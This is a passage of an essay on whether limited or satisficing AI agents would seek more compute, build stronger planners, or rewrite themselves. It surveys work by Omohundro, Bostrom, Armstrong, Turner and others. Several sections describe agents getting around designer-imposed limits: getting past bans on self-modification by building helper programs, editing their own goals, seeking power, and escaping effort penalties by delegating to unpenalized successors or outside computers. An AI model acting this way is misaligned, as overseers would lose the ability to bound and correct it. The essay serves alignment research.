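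Lipman tried to find an end to the regress itself. In his example, an agent can take $100 or choose an uncertain payment, such as $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number, but working out whether it is prime may be hard. It could attempt the calculation, buy a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language. It may be unsure how well each of these would work, and it may have further ways to find out.

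Lipman proved that an economist can keep adding these options and doubts until there is nothing left to add, although this may take infinitely many rounds. The agent picks whatever looks best to it from the completed list, which includes options for thinking more, without going through the rounds itself. Lipman's result leaves open how accurate the agent's perceptions are, and he stresses that they may be far from correct. He also notes that no procedure can resolve the agent's uncertainty about that procedure itself.

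### Upgrades that a weak searcher misses

Suppose Lipman's agent thinks the 500-digit number is equally likely to be prime or not. Either choice is then worth $100 on average, but knowing the answer would raise the average to $150, so a reliable test would be worth $50. If the agent thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that the book of algorithms contains a test it can use, it will value the book at $5 and refuse to pay $20. In fact, mathematicians have found tests that an ordinary computer can run on a number that size in less than a second.

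This agent wants the money and values the information correctly, but it doesn't know enough to recognize what the book could do for it. A weak searcher may stay weak because only a better searcher would see what an upgrade is worth. It may also never think of the upgrade. Conlisk observes that many inventions came from insights people could have had years earlier if they had drawn every possible conclusion from what they already knew.

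Practice helps less with decisions about upgrades than with everyday decisions. A purchasing program that orders brackets every day can learn how many offers to check, but it may get only one chance to replace its processor. An agent could also overvalue an upgrade. If the agent in Lipman's example were 90 percent sure the book was useful, it would pay up to $45 for it, even if the book turned out to be useless. Poor judgment about upgrades makes an agent's behaviour harder to predict and only sometimes keeps it mild.

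Limited search offers little protection against an agent seeking more compute when the upgrade is obvious. An agent can easily see that a faster processor would let it do more of what it already does. Extra speed can also make up for not knowing how long to think. Russell and Subramanian describe a program that runs a series of smaller programs, each the best for its own deadline, with deadlines of 1 second, 2, 4, 8 and so on. On a machine four times as fast, it does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline does on the original machine, whatever that deadline turns out to be. If there is no deadline but the result loses value with each second, somebody still has to tell the program when a result is good enough to stop.

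Others may also find the upgrade and offer it to the agent. Conlisk points out that part of what people pay for in schooling is learning to think, and a child can benefit from a school without designing it or estimating its value. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* aims to help people plan by using machines to find good strategies for them. Following such a strategy takes much less ability than discovering it. Similarly, the purchasing program's owner could install a better search method that the program would never have found.

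An agent can also find an upgrade by luck. If each task gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a better method, it is more likely than not to have found one after 700 tasks. After 10,000 tasks, the chance that it still hasn't is about 1 in 22,000. A thousand copies that share their discoveries could do that many tasks in the time one copy takes to do ten. The agent may need to be lucky only once, because it can use the better method to look for the next upgrade.

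## The argument that capable agents improve their own planning

An agent that stumbles on a better way to search can use it to look for the next one. Several writers on AI risk have argued that a capable agent won't have to wait for luck, because it has good reason to look for such upgrades whatever its goal happens to be. Their argument has four premises:

1. Better planning helps an agent achieve most goals.
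2. An upgrade that would improve the agent's planning exists, and the agent recognizes it.
3. The upgrade costs less than the agent gains from it.
4. The upgraded agent still has the same goal.

If these premises all hold for an agent whose ambition is low only because its search is small or expensive, the agent will expand its search. The purchasing program whose threshold is set by the cost of searching would then hold out for cheaper brackets, and the capped program would try to check more than ten offers. Critics mostly accept that the conclusion follows but dispute how often the premises are true.

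### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro has made this argument since 2007, usually with the example of a chess-playing robot. In Omohundro (2011), the robot tries to maximize its utility, defined as the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. That goal isn't about computers or programming, but the robot still has a reason to improve its algorithms and get more computing power, because both would help it beat stronger opponents.

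In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro extended this to almost any goal. Every task takes space, time, matter and usable energy, so an agent can do better by acquiring more of these or using what it has more efficiently. He calls these tendencies the acquisition drive and the efficiency drive. An agent follows these drives unless its goals reward it for doing something else.

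In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro argues that upgrades are worthwhile because an efficiency improvement uses resources once and then benefits the agent for the rest of its life. This is the break-even calculation for search that uses less compute, applied to a very long series of tasks. A robot that will play only one more game before its owner scraps it could do the same calculation and decide not to improve its algorithms.

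Even a long-lived agent wouldn't put all its resources into search. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", an agent should move resources to whichever of its parts would gain most from them, until a little more would help every part equally. Suppose another dollar spent on comparing offers saves the purchasing program $1.50, while another dollar spent on storing old price lists saves $1.20. The program should shift money from storage to search until an extra dollar saves the same amount on either. An agent that already searches too much should shift money the other way.

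*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of Omohundro's 2008 talk on his paper "The Basic AI Drives", discusses in more detail the premise that the goal survives the upgrade. An improvement is valuable because it lasts, but so would the harm if the robot accidentally changed its goal while rewriting its code. It would then play badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. Omohundro therefore expects agents to study themselves and clarify their goals before they change anything. He allows a few exceptions, such as an agent that deletes part of a bulky goal because it never expects to use that part.

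*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) raises the less reassuring possibility that a highly intelligent system might change its goal to one that is easier to achieve. A purchasing program that could edit its own target might raise it from $5 to $500 and accept the first offer. Omohundro argues that this depends on how the designer wrote the goal. If the chess robot's utility is the number in an internal register that counts wins, it can simply increase the number, but doing so gains it nothing if its utility depends on games it actually wins. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* discusses another worry, that an agent might hold back from improving itself because it could create a successor with different goals.

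Omohundro's talk also considers what happens if designers forbid upgrades, either by using the operating system to keep the robot away from its own code or by giving it a kind of revulsion to changing itself. He expects an intelligent system to treat either measure as a problem to solve, for example by building a second program to do the computations it can't do itself. The capped purchasing program could get around its limit by having another program make ten more inquiries, but it would need to be able to write and run programs. A program that can only send inquiries and compare prices can't do this, so Omohundro's prediction applies to agents that are already quite capable.

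### Agents with little computing power

In his early arguments, Omohundro assumed an agent that always takes the best possible action. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), he estimates that such an agent needs roughly N × S<sup>N</sup> × A<sup>N</sup> computational steps to plan N steps ahead, with S possible observations and A possible actions at each step. With ten observations, ten actions and ten steps, that comes to 10<sup>21</sup>, so real agents must approximate.

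Omohundro therefore looked at systems that come as close to the ideal as their computing resources allow, an idea similar to bounded optimality. With very little computing power, the best design only reacts to what it senses. As resources grow, it begins to learn, then to deliberate, then to reason about its own reasoning, and eventually to redesign itself. He concluded that weaker systems may not be able to act on their drives at first, but will be driven to increase their resources and improve themselves until they can. In his 2011 slides he goes further, predicting that every limited AI will want to improve itself, while fully rational systems have no need to.

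This claim is too strong, as an example in the same slides shows. An agent finds food when it moves left and gets a shock when it moves right, so its best strategy is always to move left. It has almost no computing power, and more would not improve its results. Better planning helps only if the task is hard enough that the agent isn't already choosing the best actions. The simplest systems, which only react to their senses, also never consider whether to upgrade, so they would not pursue an upgrade even if it would serve their goals. The prediction best fits agents in the middle of Omohundro's progression, since they can think about improving themselves and still have room to improve.

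### When more intelligence isn't worth having

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form. He argues that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these would help with many final goals in many situations, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. He includes cognitive enhancement among these goals because better reasoning tends to improve an agent's decisions, but he attaches several conditions to its inclusion.

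An agent has no general reason to want abilities it won't use. For example, a bookmaker can take money from someone whose beliefs about probabilities are inconsistent by offering bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. An agent that never bets has little to gain from fixing such inconsistencies. Similarly, information that will never change an agent's decisions is worth nothing to it, unless it values knowledge for its own sake.

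Bostrom adds that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence. Instead of upgrading its software, the purchasing program could hire a broker who knows every supplier in the market. But this wouldn't keep its choices mild, because the broker's search would lead to the same extreme offers as an upgrade.

Intelligence also takes time and effort to acquire, and then needs storage and processing, so an agent may prefer to have less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself permanently. Its most demanding search is then over, so it has less need to process complex information, and it digests part of its own brain. A purchasing program that gets new orders every day is more like the larva, because it has to keep searching.

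Some agents may have goals that involve not knowing certain facts. Others may do better by staying as they are because of how other agents would react. For instance, a commitment may be more convincing from an agent that can't easily reconsider it. Bostrom notes that considerations like these often matter for humans, sometimes more than a gain in ability.

Bostrom assigns a very high value to cognitive enhancement only in a special case, where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might gain a decisive advantage and shape the future as it prefers. A program that buys brackets is not in that position, but even a modest gain gives it a reason to upgrade if the gain outweighs the drawbacks. An agent in Bostrom's special case would go to great lengths to improve itself, which is a stronger claim than the four premises support.

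### Small gains at falling prices

Bostrom's discussion of resources suggests that the effort an upgrade takes may become a weak obstacle. He imagines a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can build a self-reproducing space probe. One successful launch would be enough to start collecting resources from a large part of the universe. Because this would take so little effort, expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were of little use.

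A superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use matter from elsewhere to build computers that work out better ways to use the planet's resources. Bostrom thinks this process could continue indefinitely, even though each improvement might add less than the one before, as long as the resources needed for each improvement kept falling.

He makes the same point with an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could repeatedly check that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Suppose it starts out 99 percent sure and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check raises its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If making a check is as bad for the agent as losing 0.05 points, it stops after two. If checks have no downside and it has nothing better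 to do, it never stops, and it has a use for any extra resources that would let it check more.

Impatience doesn't necessarily stop this either. In the earlier stopping problem, an agent that gave less weight to later tasks could refuse an upgrade because it had to give up resources now for a later benefit. Bostrom points out that if the agent will also give up the resources later, it discounts the loss and the benefit equally. An expansion that will be worthwhile in a hundred years is therefore worth planning today, even if the agent cares very little about what happens that far ahead.

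These arguments depend on resources becoming easy to acquire. Bostrom says that acquiring more may be a poor use of the resources an agent already has if it lacks the necessary technology or if competitors have already taken what was available. Most existing software is in this position to some extent, since it runs on computers that belong to somebody else.

### A program that proves its upgrades are worthwhile

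Omohundro and Bostrom describe what an agent has reason to do but don't specify how it would recognize a good upgrade. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) presents a design for a program that recognizes good upgrades by mathematical proof.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher, which looks for ways to improve the machine. The designer also supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, what is known about the environment, the resources each computation uses, and the utility the machine should maximize.

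While the problem solver works, the proof searcher runs many short programs that each try to construct a proof. It divides its time among them according to a starting probability for each program, which favours shorter ones, and gives all of them longer turns in later rounds. Each of these programs can propose new code for the machine and then try to prove a particular theorem about it, namely

expected utility if the machine switches to the new code now > expected utility if it carries on with the old code.

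If the proof succeeds, the machine checks that there is still time to make the switch and runs the new code, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. A machine could therefore begin by improving how it looks for improvements. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of one part of the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that this is worth the short time it takes, because the proof only has to show which side of the inequality is larger, not the exact value of either.

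The right-hand side includes everything the old code might do later, such as finding an even better upgrade. The machine therefore switches only when switching now is better than waiting for another upgrade. Schmidhuber proves from this that each switch is globally optimal, given the axioms and the starting search method. The design also supports the premise that the goal survives, since the machine uses its current utility to judge the new code and all later changes that code would make.

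To get this certainty, the machine has to forgo every improvement it can't prove is useful. Some improvements can't be proved useful from its axioms even with unlimited computing power, and others have proofs too long for the time and memory available. Suppose a new way of comparing suppliers would have saved money on each of the last thousand orders. A person might adopt it immediately, but a Gödel machine would first have to prove, from axioms about how future orders relate to past ones, that the new method raises expected utility.

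Finding even a short proof can take a very long time. If the programs that construct proofs use ten possible instructions, a ten-instruction program may start with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. The initial search could then take roughly 10 billion times as long to find the proof as running that program alone would. Schmidhuber calls the method optimal because this factor doesn't grow as the proofs get harder, but the search could still take longer than the machine's lifetime.

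A Gödel machine with a weak problem solver could stay mild for years and then change completely after finding one proof. Schmidhuber says we usually don't know in advance whether a provable improvement exists. An agent that accepts good evidence instead of proof would upgrade sooner and more often, but would sometimes adopt changes that make it worse.

### Would an agent with random goals improve itself?

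Bostrom argues that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts this for the sake of argument and asks what follows if we know nothing about an agent's goals. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each complete way the world could turn out gets its own random value, and no outcome is more likely than another to get a high one.

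Gallow proves that in any single decision, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse. She is therefore as likely to prefer improving her planning as leaving it alone. Her desires can concern anything, including whether she improves herself, so every set of desires that favours improving her planning has a matching set that opposes it.

With three or more options, the odds can differ. If the random values also follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow scores each act by squaring the probability of each outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, one with two equally likely outcomes scores about 0.71, and one with a hundred equally likely outcomes scores 0.1. The values of very unpredictable acts tend to average out, so such acts are rarely the best. Gallow suspects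 that cognitive enhancement leaves more to chance, because Sia can't know what she would choose afterwards. If so, she is somewhat less likely to pursue it.

Gallow also distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because trying would take time and might fail. Likewise, if Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, improving her mind first would just delay the milk. Some people reply that upgrades would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the drawbacks minor already assumes something about its desires.

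The milk example depends on there being a single errand. If the shop is 20 minutes away and a better route planner takes half an hour to install, an agent with one delivery should go without installing it. If the agent will deliver milk every day for ten years and the planner saves five minutes a trip, it should install the planner, because it will recover the half hour within a week. In both cases we can compare the options by minutes of delay, and the goal determines how much delay matters, so we don't need to guess at any further desires.

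A deeper problem is that Gallow's model has no real counterpart to enhancement. He assumes that Sia is ideally rational and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. Such an agent has no mistakes to correct and no overlooked plans to find, and Omohundro also says in his slides that it has no need to improve itself. In the model of a single decision, "enhancement" is just a label for an option whose possible outcomes have the same probabilities whatever Sia wants. A real improvement in planning would make an agent more likely to reach whichever outcomes it prefers.

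Gallow's model of decisions made in several stages comes closer to this. He finds that Sia tends to favour choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose she can later pick one of two outcomes if she stays as she is, or one of eight others if she upgrades. If her desires are random, her favourite of the ten is equally likely to be any of them, so it is among the eight 80 percent of the time. If upgrading gave her ten thousand outcomes and staying the same gave her ten, she would favour the upgrade 99.9 percent of the time.

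Counting outcomes is only a rough substitute for measuring ability, and Gallow shows how it can mislead. If Sia gets another choice each time she survives a round of Russian roulette, while the safe option ends the game, she is biased toward playing. He also notes that more options take more effort to consider, and that an agent can be more likely to choose one option than another and still be unlikely to choose it. His results are a good reason not to assume that almost any agent will seek something just because it would be useful to almost anyone. They apply much less to an agent with a known goal, like buying cheap brackets, that regularly misses good options because its search is too small.

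### Diminishing returns

An agent could accept one upgrade and then find that the next is hardly worth having. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses such diminishing returns to criticize the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish bite first. US regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014, but their research became 18 times less productive.

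Thorstad also points out that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

Steady gains like these can still matter a great deal to the agent. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 points to the chess robot's rating. After eight doublings, it has 256 times the computing power and a rating 400 points higher. Under the standard rating formula, it would take about 91 percent of the points in a match against its former self.

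Falling prices can also offset diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of the purchasing program's computing power will save $10 over its remaining orders. The first doubling costs $1, the next $2, then $4, $8 and $16. The program should buy four doublings and refuse the fifth. If the price of computing power halves, the fifth costs $8 and becomes worth buying. Each further halving justifies one more doubling, so the program keeps growing as long as prices keep falling, though never explosively.

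Bottlenecks set a firmer limit. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can run faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. For the purchasing program, the slow part might be waiting for suppliers to reply. But a tenfold improvement still makes a large difference to an agent whose threshold depends on search cost. In the uniform example, cutting the cost of a draw from 0.02 to 0.002 raises the threshold from 0.8 to about 0.94, so the agent accepts only the best 6 percent of options instead of the best 20 percent.

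Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He is arguing against claims of growth over many orders of magnitude. A mild agent can stop being mild after a much smaller improvement, particularly if it only has to adopt a better search method that already exists. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

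## What an agent with a fixed target does when it can build a stronger planner

A fixed target, unlike a limit set by the compute that search requires, doesn't loosen when offers take less compute to check. But if the purchasing program with a $5 target can write software, it could meet the target by building a second program that searches for the lowest price in the market, without stopping at $5, and letting that program place the order.

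In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong turned this possibility into a general argument. Armstrong's satisficer aims only for a set level of expected utility. If each paperclip is worth one unit of utility and the target is 9, the agent meets its target once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten paperclips, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Writing U for utility and E for expected value, Armstrong's claim is that

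E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U).

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so a satisficer can only lose expected utility on the occasions when it decides differently. Armstrong allows an exception for cases where other agents penalize maximizers for being maximizers.

A satisficer with a plan for reaching its target could instead turn itself into a maximizer and let the maximizer carry out the plan. Armstrong argues that this is easier when the plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple. That is most likely for an agent that can't search far. If only one supplier in 5,000 sells brackets for under $5, and only after weeks of haggling, the purchasing program may not be able to work out how to get that price. Installing a stronger planner and telling it to find the lowest price might take a few lines of code.

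The stronger planner doesn't have to be a maximizer. The program could build it to stop at the first price under $5, which would improve the program's searches without increasing its ambition. But the target gives the program no reason to include that stopping rule.

### A game that only a maximizer can win

BruceyB, a commenter on Armstrong's post, described a case where a satisficer has a positive reason to change. Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns those down.

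After winning the toss, Sally the satisficer takes the 9 paperclips, because they meet her target. Before the toss, her expected prize is therefore

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is too low. As a maximizer, she would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so her expected prize would be

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Only rewriting herself before the toss meets the target.

Sally runs into trouble because she applies her standard afresh at each choice. Nine paperclips are enough by themselves, but not enough to make up for the risk of getting 8. In this game, she needs the rewrite only if her target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. With a target of 8.5, she could stay as she is, and with a target of 9.5, she would refuse the 9 anyway.

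Another commenter pointed out that Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy before the toss and sticking to it, as an "updateless" agent does. She would decide at the start to refuse the 9. She would act like a maximizer in this game, but could still choose in her usual way when several strategies met her target. Armstrong replied that an updateless agent with limited reasoning might be unable to work out every strategy in advance, and might become a maximizer as a precaution. In that case, a small search budget would give the agent a reason to rewrite itself.

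Even so, Sally needs only one new rule for one evening, but if she turns herself into a maximizer, she will still be one after the show.

### Choosing among good-enough plans

A satisficer can often reach its target without changing itself. Becoming a maximizer would also meet the target, so the satisficer ranks both options equally. Which one it chooses depends on how it breaks ties, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify that.

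Simon's house seller takes the first satisfactory offer, so the order of the options matters. If the purchasing program considers ordinary purchases before it considers writing new software, it will buy its brackets and stop. A program that picks at random from all its good-enough plans is less predictable. Suppose 1 percent of those plans turn it into a maximizer. After 100 orders, the chance that it has picked one is about 63 percent. It is then unlikely to change back, because a maximizer would expect to do worse as a satisficer.

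In 2021, the computer scientist Alexander Turner studied satisficers that choose at random in this way. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the work to many other decision rules. Its simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but if he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple.

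Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the agent, in any of the six possible orders. A maximizer survives in four of the six. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the endings worth 10 and 5. It always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0, and it survives half the time in the other four. Averaged over the six orders, both agents survive two-thirds of the time, so the lower target doesn't make the agent more likely to choose death.

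The reason is that staying alive makes more endings possible. Whenever an agent's values lead it to choose death, swapping the value of death with that of the cherry or the apple can make it prefer to live. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if such swaps redirect its choices. They proved that retargetable rules favour the larger set of outcomes under most arrangements of the values. They call this a tendency to seek power, because an agent that survives or gains resources can bring about more outcomes. In a summary of the paper, Turner says the results also cover agents that draw a few plans at random and take the best. The purchasing program with a hard cap of ten works in much the same way.

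Weak search can limit this tendency. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, a player who leaves the first room can reach far more situations than one who stays, so leaving is better under most ways of assigning rewards. But the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to get out of the room, so no change to its rewards can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to be far easier to redirect. An agent with weak search may therefore not show which behaviour its goal rewards until its search improves.

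Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them, so we can learn little about what it will do by counting rearrangements. The count also depends on how we describe the options. Thorstad imagines replacing the single state "shut down" with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. The theorem then implies that most arrangements of values favour entering this "Dreamland", even though it is hardly different from being shut down.

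The 1 percent in the bracket example has the same weakness, since renting a server from any of a thousand companies could count as one plan or as a thousand. Turner's result is a good reason not to assume that a satisficer will choose a modest plan, but we can't use it to estimate how often a particular satisficer will choose an ambitious one.

Giving an agent several targets at once would rule out some plans. The manufacturer might want brackets that cost less than $5, arrive by Friday and pass a safety test. One of Armstrong's readers argued that maximizing one of these could ruin the others. Armstrong answered that an agent can combine its targets into a single score, the smallest margin by which a plan clears any of them, and that a maximizer could then pursue that score. The reader replied that a plan that does well on many targets is less likely to neglect something people care about.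 That seems right, but the protection comes from listing the right targets, not from the agent's willingness to settle for enough.

### A ceiling on outcomes

Armstrong's satisficer, Sally, judges plans by expected utility, so she can accept strange gambles. She would be content with a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of making 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, because the expected number is 10. A designer could instead cap the utility of the outcome, so that paperclips after the ninth add nothing. This makes the gamble almost worthless. It also removes Sally's reason to rewrite herself, because 9 and 10 paperclips now count the same and she expects 8.5 units of utility whether or not she does.

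This agent already maximizes its utility, but that utility can't go above 9. It may still have reason to build a stronger planner to make its nine paperclips more certain, just as Bostrom's agent keeps checking its 32 paperclips as long as checking has no downside.

Costs also affect an agent with Armstrong's kind of target. If rewriting herself costs Sally at least half a paperclip, she does no worse by staying as she is. If it costs less, she does better by rewriting herself but still falls short of 9. Her rule specifies only when she is content, so it doesn't determine what she does when no option reaches 9.

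Some of Armstrong's readers preferred to define a satisficer as an agent that subtracts a penalty for the effort of finding a plan from the plan's value. Such an agent has no fixed target, because its threshold for accepting a plan depends on that penalty.

### Approving of oneself and of others

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes two properties a designer might want in an agent that can modify itself. A reflectively consistent agent can approve of building another agent that makes decisions the same way it does, while a reflectively stable agent builds only such agents.

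Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives the example of a satisficer that approves any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. It can approve building another satisficer that it expects to reach 0.95, but it can also approve building a maximizer that it expects to reach 0.99. An agent that values only paperclips, by contrast, is reflectively stable in what it values, because it builds only agents that also value paperclips.

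In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong says satisficers aren't even reflectively consistent, since they sometimes prefer becoming maximizers to staying as they are. Sally can't approve of a successor like herself before the coin toss. Yudkowsky's claim holds if a satisficer only needs to be able to approve of its own kind in some situations, and Armstrong's holds if it must be able to in all of them.

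The same rule permits waste. Arbital's *Other-izing*, an article on a reference site that covers AI alignment, points out that an agent with a plan worth 0.98 could mix in a small chance of a worthless plan and still reach 0.95. On those figures, it could choose to fail about 3 percent of the time. The article also considers "meliorizers", which replace their current plan only with a better one. They can approve of other meliorizers, but may also expect to do better as maximizers.

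Lacking reflective stability is a particular problem for an agent with little computing power, because it has to hand much of its work to tools and helpers. According to Arbital's *Mild optimization*, at many steps in a computation, taking the highest-ranked solution is just as easy as taking a random good one. For example, when the purchasing program sorts offers by price, taking the top one is at least as easy as picking at random from those under $5.

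If the program picks the top offer out of ten, its choice is unlikely to be extreme. But if it asks an outside service to rank every offer in the market, the top one will be the most extreme of them all. The program can then make an extreme choice without any change to its own code. Arbital compares this to a clever person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work, which takes the person only a modest effort but may lead the AI to make a much greater one.

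Arbital suggests that a satisficer is sure to stay mild only if it does all its own thinking with fixed, known methods that never maximize, and builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. An agent that needs help because it can't search far will find that condition hard to meet. Researchers are trying to prove which properties agents keep when they modify themselves, but the basic results Demski sketches in *Understanding Trust* (2025) are for agents that maximize expected utility. Other proposals change how the agent chooses, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from a top fraction of the options.

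### Ruling out too much success

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility meets a minimum, with no upper limit. In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong explains that a plan with higher expected utility meets any minimum that a lower one meets. Whatever a maximizer would choose is therefore acceptable to a satisficer, as long as any plan is.

Armstrong's "doubly bounded satisficer" also has a ceiling, so it aims to keep its expected utility between two values. Suppose it will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and must pick one as its payoff. Picking at random gives 1/2 on average, and always taking the larger number gives 2/3. An agent aiming for an average very close to 1/2 can pick at random but must not maximize its payoff, while an agent aiming for one very close to 2/3 has to maximize or come very near to it.

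It could take the larger of the two numbers when both are above 1/2 and otherwise pick one at random, which averages 25/48, or about 0.52. (Armstrong gives 19/48, but that calculation uses 1/3 as the average of the larger of two numbers above 1/2, when it should be 5/6.) Armstrong notes that no natural utility function would lead a maximizer to follow this rule.

*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (2023) applies a similar idea to agents that learn from rewards. In an orchard, for example, a satisficer tries to harvest at least a set number of apples on average. An "aspiring" agent tries to make its average equal to that number, or keep it within a range. It therefore has a reason to turn down a successor that would harvest too many.

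An agent that aims for a moderate expected value can still take extreme actions. Armstrong points out that it can choose at random between an extreme plan and a useless one. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent that wants an expected value of 0.5 could toss a coin, then do everything in its power to succeed if it lands heads and do nothing if it lands tails.

The agent may also avoid learning things. If it is content to be about 50 percent sure of success, it has a reason not to watch a video that would show whether it has succeeded. Armstrong calls the design highly unstable and expects it to turn itself into something else very fast. Ruling out maximizers as successors therefore does not ensure that the next agent will be mild.

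### Charging for time or thought

A designer could instead include a penalty for effort in the agent's goal. Limiting effort would then serve that goal, whereas the agent might have reason to delete a separate rule that limited its effort.

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors proposed an agent that maximizes

U(T) − λT.

Here T is the time at which the agent chooses to finish, U(T) is a bounded score for the state of the world at that time, and λ is the penalty per unit of time. If U runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.01 per hour, the agent has no reason to work for more than 100 hours, since the penalty would then exceed the best possible score.

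It will usually stop much sooner. Suppose each hour of work halves the chance of failure. The sixth hour reduces that chance from 3.1 to 1.6 percent, a gain of about 0.016, which is more than the penalty of 0.01. The seventh would gain only 0.008, so the agent stops after six hours.

On a processor ten times as fast, each halving takes six minutes and carries a penalty of only 0.001. The agent now makes nine halvings and reduces the chance of failure to 0.2 percent. It finishes in 54 minutes instead of six hours, but it has pursued its goal harder. A time penalty therefore leaves the agent with a reason to want faster hardware, and the agent becomes less mild once it has that hardware.

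Linsefors based the penalty on physical time rather than computing steps, partly because time still counts when the agent hands its task to a successor. But the successor may be much faster, and the penalty doesn't cover anything it does after T. Linsefors suggested adding a reward for switching off the agent and all its successors by T. It was hard to define "off" objectively, and the best available definition relied on human judgment.

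Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, considers a penalty for the computation an agent uses to make decisions. An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process in the world, such as a program running on a chip, so its goal can refer to that process. Kinniment's model is again the stopping problem with uniform payoffs, with a fixed penalty for each plan the agent examines. At 0.02 per plan, the threshold is 0.8. A faster processor doesn't change the threshold, because the penalty depends on the number of plans, not the time taken to examine them.

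Kinniment suggests that this kind of mildness might be reflectively stable by default, because the agent still maximizes its whole utility, including the penalty for computation. It may switch itself off once further computation would lower its score. But a commenter asked why it wouldn't build a copy of itself without the penalty.

Whether an agent does better by building a stronger planner depends on whether the penalty for search also applies to the planner's search. Suppose the agent expects a score of 0.8, after the penalty, if it searches for a plan itself, and building a successor subtracts 0.05. If the successor's search isn't penalized, the successor can keep searching until it finds a plan worth almost 1, so delegating gives the agent nearly 0.95. If the successor's search is penalized at the same rate, the successor also ends up with 0.8, so delegating gives the agent only 0.75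 and it does better to search for itself.

Kinniment considers the broader kind of penalty very difficult to specify, because it would have to count the thinking an agent delegates against the agent, but not all the thinking people do in the future.

A charge with a loophole might still offer some protection, because an agent that stops at the first good-enough plan may stop before it finds the loophole. Suppose one plan in 1,000 delegates the thinking to a helper that the charge doesn't cover, and the agent doesn't know in advance that such plans exist. With a threshold of 0.8, the agent will find one in about 0.5 percent of its searches. If the charge falls to 0.0002 per plan, the threshold rises to 0.98 and the agent examines about ten times as many plans, so it will find one in nearly 5 percent of its searches.

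The protection is also unlikely to last. Kinniment notes that an agent with the same chance of escape at every step will almost certainly escape in the end, much as an agent with enough tasks will probably find an upgrade by luck. Even a partial escape reduces the compute that thinking takes, so the next search goes further and is more likely to find another way out. The agent's behaviour could therefore change quite suddenly from mild to extreme.

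An agent that already knows about the helper doesn't need luck to find it. A designer could penalize the agent for both elapsed time and its own computation. Slow helpers would then add to the penalty, and faster hardware wouldn't reduce the penalty for the agent's own thinking. But the agent could still avoid nearly all of both penalties by using a helper that ran on a thousand outside computers and finished within a minute.

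## Why a limited agent might decline to upgrade itself

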